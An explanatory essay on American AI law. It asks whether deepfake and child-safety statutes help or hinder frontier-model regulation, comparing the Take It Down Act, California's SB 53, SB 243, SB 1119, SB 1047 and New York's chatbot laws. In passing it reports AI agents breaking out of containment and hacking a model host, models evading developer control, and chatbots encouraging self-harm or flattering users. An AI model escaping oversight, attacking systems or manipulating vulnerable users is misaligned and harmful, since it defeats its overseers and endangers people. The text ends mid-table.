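# Do laws on deepfakes and child safety lead to frontier AI regulation or replace it?

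## The two kinds of AI law and the two claims about them

American legislatures write two kinds of law about artificial intelligence. A *harm-specific law* targets one kind of AI harm that is already occurring, such as sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images of real people) or chatbots that encourage teenagers to hurt themselves. A *frontier law* places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models because those models could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon.

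Harm-specific proposals are far more common than frontier ones. The policy writer Dean Ball estimated in *On AI and Children* (2026) that state legislators introduced dozens of AI child-safety bills in 2025, and he expected well over a hundred in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that three states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted a frontier law by October 2026. Many bills fail, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the imbalance is real. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether this narrow lawmaking helps or hinders frontier law.

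### A harm-specific law: the Take It Down Act

The best-known federal example is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It creates a criminal offense and a duty to remove content.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online. This covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", the Act's term for images made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Publishing a forgery of an adult is a crime only if the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting. The image must also not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must have meant to cause harm or have caused it. If the forgery shows a minor, the publisher must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse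 or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime.

The removal duty applies to "covered platforms", which are mostly public websites and apps whose main business is hosting what users post. Once the person in an image sends a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty, which took effect on 19 May 2026 after platforms had a year to prepare, according to the National Law Review.

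The offence is publishing a forgery, so a person who makes one and keeps it on a laptop has not committed it. A single image of one person is enough to trigger the Act. Unless the company that trained the image model also runs a covered platform, the Act does not require it to test, file or disclose anything, even if its model produces thousands of such images.

Harm-specific laws can apply to developers too. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, software that makes people in photographs appear naked, and xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has sued to block the ban. Masnick, in *nudify*, thinks the tools are indefensible but the lawsuit is a good one, because the legislature drafted the ban so broadly that it probably violates the First Amendment. Laws on companion chatbots also bind developers. These laws are harm-specific because each deals with one kind of harm that already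 has victims, though who must comply varies a lot from law to law.

### A frontier law: California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

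Another threshold concerns the danger itself. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Scale alone isn't enough. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
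- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, follow that framework, and review it every year. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Developers of either size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees whose job is to assess or manage such incidents are protected from retaliation if they speak up. This group is fairly small,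 and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules or making misleading statements about them. The law sets no safety standard that a model has to meet. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, counts this as a gap, since nothing in Californian law sets a minimum standard for release. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends the design on the grounds that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. On this view, a disclosure law produces the evidence for better rules later.

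The main duties under SB 53 begin when a company crosses the computing and revenue thresholds, before anyone has been hurt. The Take It Down Act also requires every covered platform to set up a removal process and post a clear notice of it in advance, but the duty to take down an image starts only with a valid request. Incident reporting is an exception within SB 53, because most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, state officials concluded that the episode fell below the reporting threshold, even though the law addresses loss of control.

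Sources disagree about how many models SB 53 covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the threshold orders of magnitude above any existing model, yet estimated that five to eight companies came under the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* used estimates from the research group Epoch AI and named three models above the threshold as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The CSIS count is more believable because it names the models, though it will soon be out of date. Under either account, SB 53 binds only a handful of firms, whereas the Take It Down Act applies to anyone who uses the internet.

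### The two claims, and a third possibility

The *stepping-stone claim* is that passing harm-specific laws makes effective frontier law more likely, earlier or stronger than it would otherwise have been. The *substitute claim* is that passing them makes it less likely, later or weaker. Suppose a state passes a deepfake law. Let F₁ be the strength of the frontier law it has ten years later, and F₀ the strength of the one it would have had without the deepfake law. F₁ is greater than F₀ if the stepping-stone claim is right, and smaller if the substitute claim is right. Only F₁ can be observed, because the state did pass the deepfake law.

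A single number also can't show both when a frontier law passes and how strong it is. A narrow law could bring a frontier law forward by two years but leave it weaker, and each side could then claim to be right. Judgments also depend on what people think would have happened if the narrow law had failed. They will tend to see substitution if they think a broader bill would have taken its place, but not if they think nothing would have.

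F₁ and F₀ may also be about the same, because the two kinds of law develop separately, and this possibility deserves more attention than it gets. CSIS traces the frontier bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which supplied the computing threshold most of them use, to the international safety summits, and to a fairly small circle of experts, companies and civil-society groups who worked on several of the bills at once. California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a much heavier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the expert report he then commissioned. Child safety plays no part in this history. The findings that open SB 53 cite the expert report, hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and mention neither children nor deepfakes.

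Newsom's next move also fits the view that frontier regulation arose separately from laws on deepfakes and child safety. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the vetoed bill. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributed the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents, which are a frontier problem. But separate origins do not prove that concern about child safety had no effect on whether frontier bills passed. A bill's findings record what its drafters wanted to cite, and public anger about chatbots and children could have won votes for SB 53 without leaving any trace in its text.

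### Why the order of passage settles nothing

The Take It Down Act became law four months before SB 53, but narrow laws would tend to come first whichever of the three accounts is right, so the order is no reason to prefer any of them. A deepfake victim can testify at a hearing, and few legislators want to vote against a victim, while the case for a frontier law rests largely on harm that has not happened yet.

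A common cause would also produce this pattern. If the public is growing more worried about AI in general, both kinds of law become easier to pass, and the easier kind passes first without helping the other. The substitute claim fits the dates too. Its supporters could argue that SB 53 is far lighter than SB 1047 because some of the pressure for regulation had shifted to narrower causes, though CSIS gives a simpler explanation, that industry fought the heavier provisions. The laws also came from different legislatures. Congress passed the Take It Down Act and California passed SB 53, but Congress had enacted no frontier law by June 2026, when the CSIS analysis ends.

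### Who has argued the point

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, comes closest to stating the substitute claim in full. He wrote *AI & Child Safety* after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a teenager's suicide. He argues that policy gets made when an abstract technology affects something voters already care about, and that age gates and child-specific modes use up that opportunity because they let companies and legislators call the matter closed. He argues that they also shift blame, since once a child-safety rule is in force, a developer can respond to the next tragedy by blaming the child who got around it, the parents or the school.

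Leicht's evidence is uneven. There is a decent case that people get around age limits, with examples from pornography, gambling, social media and the surge in downloads of VPNs, which hide a user's location, after Britain's Online Safety Act took effect. This shows that narrow rules work badly, but not that they reduce support for broad ones. Leicht presents the claim that AI companies were lobbying for narrow rules as a suspicion ("I strongly suspect"). The proposed alternative, in which licensed private bodies check developers against publicly set goals, is meant more for near-term harms than long-term risks. Leicht does want federal frontier law eventually and thinks this is a good time to lay its foundations, but worries first that a narrow fix would waste the chance for a wider debate about persuasive AI and the people who use it.

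*Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* (Stokel-Walker, 2025) makes the opposing case, that popular child-safety measures may lay the groundwork for wider action. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at the children's media group Common Sense Media, told Stokel-Walker that concern about children had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", where before the talk had been about beating China. This contradicts Leicht less than it seems to, because Weiss is talking about the issue of child safety, and Leicht agrees that the issue creates an opening for frontier law. Leicht objects to the narrow statutes that close that opening. Public attention to child safety could therefore help frontier law even as the resulting statutes harm it.

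Weiss wanted more than a narrow statute. Common Sense Media backed a California bill, AB 1064, whose original version would have required AI products to undergo a safety audit before children used them. The legislature weakened the bill, and Newsom then vetoed it.

Two others quoted by Stokel-Walker focus more on how to design the rules than on whether one kind of law leads to the other. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, was glad of the attention to children but feared a patchwork of laws, each treating a different risk in a different way. He would prefer federal requirements for transparency and auditing at frontier companies, with risks to children handled inside that framework. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, favours safety by design, which means regulating how companies build a product instead of listing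 the harms it must not cause. Such rules can cover risks nobody has thought of yet, and they also protect adults, who are just as susceptible to a flattering chatbot. Both positions imply that a duty to test gives a later frontier law much more to build on than a ban on one feature does, though neither predicts how a narrow law will affect frontier law.

Ball is content with narrow rules. The child-safety law that Ball considers prudent would make large AI companies offer age verification or detection, content guardrails for minors and parental controls, which is nearly the same package that Leicht calls a trap. Ball admits that some children will move to unregulated models hosted abroad. Ball also points out that lawsuits had pushed OpenAI towards these measures before any statute required them. If so, the courts would keep up the pressure even without a narrow law, and passing one would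 do less to help or hinder frontier regulation.

Ball adds that some political actors see themselves as fighting a broader war against AI and treat child safety as a "useful entry point". Ball names none of them and has since moved to OpenAI, as Ziosi records. If Ball is right, at least some campaigners are acting on a stepping-stone theory, though a general fight against AI could easily lead to something other than a law on catastrophic risk.

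None of these writers tested their claim, and most were writing to influence a pending decision. Testing it would mean looking for ways that a narrow law affects a frontier law. The effect could come through the legal text, if drafters reuse a definition or a duty, or through the courts, if rulings about harmed users also apply to decisions made during development. A narrow law could train auditors and give agencies staff and experience, which may or may not carry over to frontier regulation. It could shift public opinion by raising expectations or by satisfying them. It could also change company strategy, since a firm that endorses a cheap rule may find it easier to resist an expensive one. Finally, legislators could use protections for children as a bargaining chip.

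## How companion chatbot laws regulate general-purpose models

The wording of companion chatbot laws can cover ChatGPT and Gemini as well as apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer friendship or romance with an invented character. Because the makers of ChatGPT and Gemini train frontier models, these laws are a good place to look for legal text that a frontier law could reuse.

### New York's law turns on design

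New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". To qualify, a system must remember earlier sessions and the user's preferences, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts customer-service bots, systems that a business uses only internally, and anything "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

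The reference to marketing gives the maker of a general assistant a decent defence. OpenAI, for example, could argue that it sells ChatGPT mainly for work and study. But *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a later Californian bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that ChatGPT can "act like a friend".

An operator, meaning whoever provides the companion to users, has two duties. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) requires the operator to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at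 least every three hours while it continues. Neither section requires the operator to publish its protocol or report to the state.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025), the attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $15,000 a day in penalties, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Users cannot sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

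### SB 243 turns on capability

Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, two weeks after SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) drops New York's question about what the maker intended. Suppose a company sells an assistant for writing, coding and research, and the assistant has a warm tone and remembers past chats. The definition has three elements:

- The product must be an AI system with a natural language interface. Users type or speak to the assistant, so it qualifies.
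- It must give adaptive, human-like responses. The assistant fits each reply to what the user has just written, so it qualifies again.
- It must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The warm tone is an anthropomorphic feature, and the memory lets a relationship carry on from one day to the next.

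The last element depends on what the chatbot is "capable" of, so it doesn't matter that the company never advertised companionship or that most customers only want help with a spreadsheet. The case would be weaker without the memory, because each conversation would start with no record of earlier ones.

SB 243 exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. The company would find this exemption hard to use because somebody will eventually ask the assistant for personal advice, such as how to handle a break-up. The exemptions for video-game characters that discuss only the game and for simple smart speakers don't cover the assistant either.

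The Assembly committee's staff also concluded that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. Before the bill became law, the law firm Crowell warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the definition might even cover a bank's financial-wellness bot or a "study buddy" on an education site. Courts don't have to follow either reading, and "social needs" is vague enough for companies to dispute.

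SB 243 bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also publish details of the protocol, disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

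Operators have extra duties to users they know are minors. They must tell these users they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Because these duties depend on knowing that a user is a minor, they give operators some reason not to find out how old their users are.

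From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data. SB 243 names no agency to enforce these duties, but anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages equal to the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation.

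New York has since moved towards California's approach, going in about a year from regulating products that imitate a friend to regulating almost any chatbot a child might use. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second chatbot law, S9051B, which bans twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors from January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes the law's definition, which covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" and does not require a relationship. Customer-service and research bots are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else.

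### The veto of AB 1064, and what came back

When Newsom signed SB 243, he also vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis that reprints the veto message, lists this conduct, which includes encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, offering unsupervised therapy, engaging in sexual exchanges, and putting validation of the user ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.

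Newsom's stated reason was that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. An industry coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association had made the same argument. It objected that a general-purpose model might give ordinary weight-loss tips to a child who had never mentioned having an eating disorder. Because no developer could show that its model was incapable of this, the coalition argued, the safe course would be to exclude everyone under 18. The objection has force because a language model can produce almost any text in response to some prompt, and the bill restricted models that were foreseeably capable of harmful output, however rarely they produced it.

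The veto is a small, well-documented case of one law displacing another. In his veto message, Newsom cited SB 243 as the state's response to the problem. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that some trade groups had come to support SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064, while Common Sense Media and others had withdrawn their support for SB 243 because they thought amendments had weakened it. Both sponsors had wanted Newsom to sign both bills. Newsom might have vetoed AB 1064 even without SB 243, since his objection about a total ban didn't depend on it.

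But the displacement lasted less than a year. Newsom promised to build on SB 243 in 2026, and Senator Steve Padilla, its author, predicted it would be the "bedrock for further regulation". After OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure and then put it on hold, Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks took up its framework in the legislature. Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026.

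Much of AB 1064 returned in SB 1119 with a different legal test. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take "reasonable measures to prevent" fourteen kinds of behaviour towards children. These include sexual content, attempts at diagnosis or treatment, encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, and discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult. AB 1064's rule on validating users became a rule against excessive flattery, with no test of factual accuracy. SB 1119 also restored the independent audits that the legislature had cut from AB 1064, but omitted the earlier bill's ban on offering a chatbot that might foreseeably misbehave.

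That omission matters for frontier law because the "not foreseeably capable" standard is the closest thing in these bills to a rule that a developer must show a model cannot do something dangerous before releasing it. The standard failed in California even though it was applied to a popular cause.

### What SB 1119 requires

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and exempts chatbots that a university offers only for education or that an employer offers only to its workers. Operators must either determine each user's age, relying mainly on signals that operating systems and app stores will send, or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that bars children avoids most of SB 1119's duties but must publish how it checks ages.

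Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risk of physical, financial or severe psychological harm to children, serious intrusions on their privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The assessment must describe how the operator tested for these harms. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks (standard tests anyone can run) must justify that choice. The operator must then reasonably mitigate the risks it finds.

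The operator must also set defaults for children that turn off memory and push notifications, limit each session to an hour, and limit daily use to two hours. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must publish a child safety policy and give outsiders a way to report incidents to the operator.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue for damages over many of the violations.

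Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's extra protections for known minors, probably from 1 January, when most Californian laws take effect. Unless another statute fills the gap, children could have fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026.

### A child mentions suicide

Suppose a 15-year-old has been using the assistant for homework and writes one evening that she has been thinking about killing herself.

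If New York's first law covers the assistant, the operator must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect the message and refer her to a crisis service. SB 243 also requires a referral, whatever her age, and a protocol to keep the assistant from producing suicide or self-harm content. If the operator knows she is a minor, the three-hour reminders apply as well. The operator later includes her referral in the total it reports to the state, without giving her name. SB 243 does not require anyone to call her parents or read the conversation.

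SB 1119 adds requirements from July 2027. The operator must already have determined her age or be treating all users as children. Its protocol must offer timely support and a clear referral. It must also take reasonable measures to ensure that the assistant doesn't discourage her from talking to an adult or encourage her to rely on it for emotional support. If the operator decides there is a credible and imminent threat, it must give her a direct connection to a crisis line, notify a parent whose account is linked to hers, or do both. It can notify the parent only if this would not put her at risk of serious harm, and it must tell her that it is doing so.

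If the operator notifies a child's parent, or learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. If the parents don't yet know, the operator must tell them where practicable. It doesn't have to send the state a report on the child's case.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 and New York's law as among the first enacted statutes on companion chatbots. Both laws prescribe part of what a model should do during a conversation, whereas the Take It Down Act requires a platform to remove an image after a victim identifies it. Under the chatbot laws, a company has to recognise a dangerous situation from what a user writes, respond in a set way and, in California, count how often it does so.

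A later law could apply the same sequence to other dangers. The Assembly committee describes an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not alerted Canadian police. So the company could detect the danger but had no duty to report it. The suicide protocols in SB 243 and SB 1119 would not have created that duty, because they deal with self-harm. But a legislature could borrow much of their structure to make companies report users who seem to be planning an attack or looking for help with a biological weapon.

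### The duties beside those of SB 53

| | SB 243 and SB 1119 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to Californians, with a few exemptions | Developers that train models above a computing threshold; most duties also depend on revenue |
| Published plan | Suicide protocol and child safety policy | Framework for catastrophic risk |
| Risk assessment | Before release, with a duty to reasonably mitigate risks to children | Summary with each new frontier model, with no set level of safety |
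| Incidents | Yearly count of crisis referrals | Report on each critical safety incident, within 15 days or 24 hours |
| Conduct in conversation | Crisis referrals, disclosures and fourteen behaviours to prevent | Nothing |
| Internal use of models | Nothing | Regular risk summaries to the state |
| Theft of models | Nothing | Framework must cover the security of unreleased models |
| Staff who raise concerns | Nothing | Protection from retaliation for some employees |
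| Largest penalty | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation, plus private lawsuits | $1 million per violation |

The requirement to publish a safety plan is the part of companion chatbot law that transfers most easily to frontier AI law. Under both SB 243 and SB 53, the company writes its own safety document and puts it online, where journalists and prosecutors can compare it with what the company does. Newsom signed SB 243 after SB 53, so it can't have been the model for SB 53. More likely, Californian drafters were using the same technique for both problems.

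SB 1119's risk assessment is tougher than anything in SB 53 in that operators must reduce the risks they find, whereas SB 53 lets developers set their own standard and then holds them to it. A future frontier bill could copy this requirement. SB 1119 also lets an operator reuse an assessment made under another law if the scope is substantially similar. An assessment of whether a model can help make a nerve agent would be unlikely to qualify, so in practice a company would do the two assessments separately.

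Counts of crisis referrals are hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more users are in danger, that detection has improved, or that the system has started sending the hotline number to users who aren't in danger. A low number could mean that the detector doesn't work. SB 53 instead requires reports on particular events, which officials can use to learn what went wrong. The habit of logging and classifying dangerous conversations would be useful for frontier regulation, even though the referral counts would not.

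Much of frontier law has no counterpart in the chatbot statutes. SB 1119 requires an assessment before release, earlier than SB 243's duties apply, but not for a model that the company never offers to the public. All four chatbot laws, two in New York and two in California, exempt some internal or workplace uses, while SB 53's regular risk summaries cover internal use. A developer could run a model inside the company for months, have a copy stolen, or discover that the model can plan a cyberattack, without triggering any duty under a companion chatbot law.

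The laws also bind different companies. If a start-up builds a companion app on a model rented from a frontier developer, the start-up is normally the operator. The developer has duties under SB 243 only for chatbots it makes available itself. OpenAI and Google are operators because they run popular chatbots, but a frontier developer that sold only to businesses could largely avoid SB 243's requirements.

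Drafters borrow from one another, at least within child safety. AB 1064 took its definition of a companion chatbot from New York's first law. The Assembly committee says that New York's second law built on AB 1064, and in July 2026 it suggested that SB 1119's author consider aligning that bill with New York's. The enacted SB 1119 bans simulating romantic interest and claiming a special relationship with the child, which the July version did not. Wording from a vetoed bill can therefore reach another state's law within a year. None of these borrowings put the wording into a law on catastrophic risk.

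### Compliance, and children who go elsewhere

There is little public evidence on compliance since January 2026, partly because SB 243's first reports aren't due until July 2027 and New York's first law requires none. The Assembly committee lists safety measures that companies have adopted, such as OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's ban on users under 18. But the companies announced these in September and October 2025, before SB 243 took effect, and the committee links them to lawsuits and public concern. The measures show that companies can make such changes, but provide little evidence of whether the statute caused any.

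The largest state action so far does not settle the matter either. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. The states sued under general consumer-protection laws, and their allegations are not findings about compliance with SB 243.

Even full compliance by the big companies might not protect every child. Ball argues that rules which make children's AI use more visible to parents or the state will drive some children to websites outside the United States that offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For example, a child whose parent uses ChatGPT's controls to block homework help could get that help from a foreign site that ignores the law, with fewer safeguards and without the parent being able to see it. *When Age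 Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives a similar warning and adds that children may run such models on their own computers.

This is a prediction, and neither Ball nor CSMaP measured how many children would switch. The number probably depends on the rule. A crisis referral gives a teenager little reason to switch, but a two-hour limit or a message to a parent gives a strong one, so SB 1119 is more likely to drive children away than SB 243.

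Ball extends the point to all regulation of AI models, but the consequences of incomplete coverage differ. A child-safety law achieves most of its purpose if it protects nine children in ten. A frontier law could bind the same share of developers and still fail if one of the rest releases a model that can help someone start an epidemic.

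## The duty of care, from children's online safety to catastrophic risk

A *duty of care* requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm but lets it choose the steps, whereas California's chatbot laws name the behaviour that a company must prevent. Members of Congress have tried since 2022 to place such a duty on the social media platforms that children use, and since 2024 legislators have proposed similar duties for frontier developers. The duty looks like the easiest part of child-safety law to reuse, because its wording barely has to change to cover a different harm.

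### From the factory to the news feed

The duty of care comes from the law of negligence. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage which was not too remote. In *Online harm reduction* (2019), Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and William Perrin, a former government adviser, argued that Parliament should write a duty for social media companies into statute instead of leaving the matter to judges. They noted that British courts rarely compensate distress short of a psychiatric illness, and rarely hold a company liable for what a third party did. A statute can settle both points, and it lets a regulator act against carelessness without proving that it injured a particular person.

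Their model was the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, under which British employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". If a £500 guard would stop a factory saw from injuring several people a year, the employer has to fit it. An employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Employers do not break the law by failing to guard against an unknown danger.

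A legislature that writes a duty of care has to decide who owes it, whom it protects, which harms count, how much care is enough, who judges that, and whether they judge it before or after someone is harmed. Woods and Perrin wanted the duty to bind social media and large-group messaging services of any size. It would protect users and also non-users, such as a woman whose intimate pictures appear on a site she has never joined. Parliament would list the main harms, which in their proposal included threats, fraud, terrorism and state-sponsored cyber warfare. An independent regulator, preferably the communications regulator Ofcom, would decide how much care was reasonable, and individuals could not sue.

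The regulator would use a method from pollution control. It would agree with the company on a test for a particular harm and run the test. The company would then spend money on reducing the measured harm, and the regulator would test again. If the results did not improve, the company would face sanctions.

### What Parliament made of it

The British government took up the idea within weeks. The University of Essex's *Social media reforms receive conditional welcome from our internet law expert* (2019) reported that the White Paper included elements of the proposal, though Woods thought its scope too limited. According to Carnegie UK Trust, the charity that published the proposal, the duty of care stayed at the core of the Online Safety Bill.

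The Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, broke the single duty into several narrower ones. For example, the company behind a video app that many teenagers use must assess how likely children are to come across pornography or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and how far features such as the recommendation feed add to the risk. It must then take proportionate measures to keep that material away from children, and reassess the risk before any significant change to the app's design. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

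Ofcom also writes codes of practice, and a company that adopts the measures in a code counts as having met the duty that the code covers. It can use other measures if it can show that they work. The codes clarify what "proportionate" means, but a company that has adopted every recommended measure has little legal reason to do more about a danger that Ofcom overlooked. That would be a serious weakness for frontier models, where the worst danger may be one that nobody has listed.

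The Act is awkward to apply to AI. CSMaP noted in 2025 that Ofcom had said the Act applied to chatbots and generative AI, but had conceded that it was still unclear how to turn its duties into workable rules for them.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The American counterpart is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, first introduced in 2022. The Senate version would require social media platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors, according to MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026).

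The text that the senators introduced in 2025 would require a platform to take reasonable care that design features such as autoplay and notifications do not contribute to listed harms, including eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. The duty would apply only where a "reasonable and prudent person" would agree that the harm was foreseeable and that the feature contributed to it. A platform would not have to stop a teenager from deliberately searching for something. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty.

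KOSA's duty of care is not in force. The House passed a package of children's bills by 267 to 117 in June 2026 but left the duty out (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then approved KOSA unanimously on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Congress therefore has no federal duty towards children to extend to frontier AI, and any senators who copied KOSA's duty would be copying it from a bill rather than a law.

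### SB 1047's reasonable care

California came close to enacting a duty of care for frontier AI developers in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded the computing threshold that SB 53 later used. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparable harm caused in a few other ways.

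Before training, the developer needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

SB 1047 also gave courts some guidance on what counted as "reasonable" care. They would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. The comparison would have counted against a developer that did much less than its competitors, but it would not have revealed carelessness shared by the whole industry.

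SB 1047's duty of reasonable care applied before any harm occurred, but after amendments in August 2024, the attorney general could seek the largest fines only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care.

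### The Senate draft of September 2026

The idea came back in Washington two years later. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft could also displace part of SB 53, because it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some risks, including the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

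*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, describes how the duty would be enforced. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. The developer would have to show that it had been careful before anyone was hurt, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the injured person has to prove carelessness.

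Everything known about the draft comes from aides and lobbyists. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that nobody had published a text, and Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". President Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, and the talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

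| | Online Safety Act (children's duties) | KOSA (Senate version) | SB 1047 | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Services that children are likely to use | Social media and similar platforms | Developers of very large, costly models | Developers of the most advanced models |
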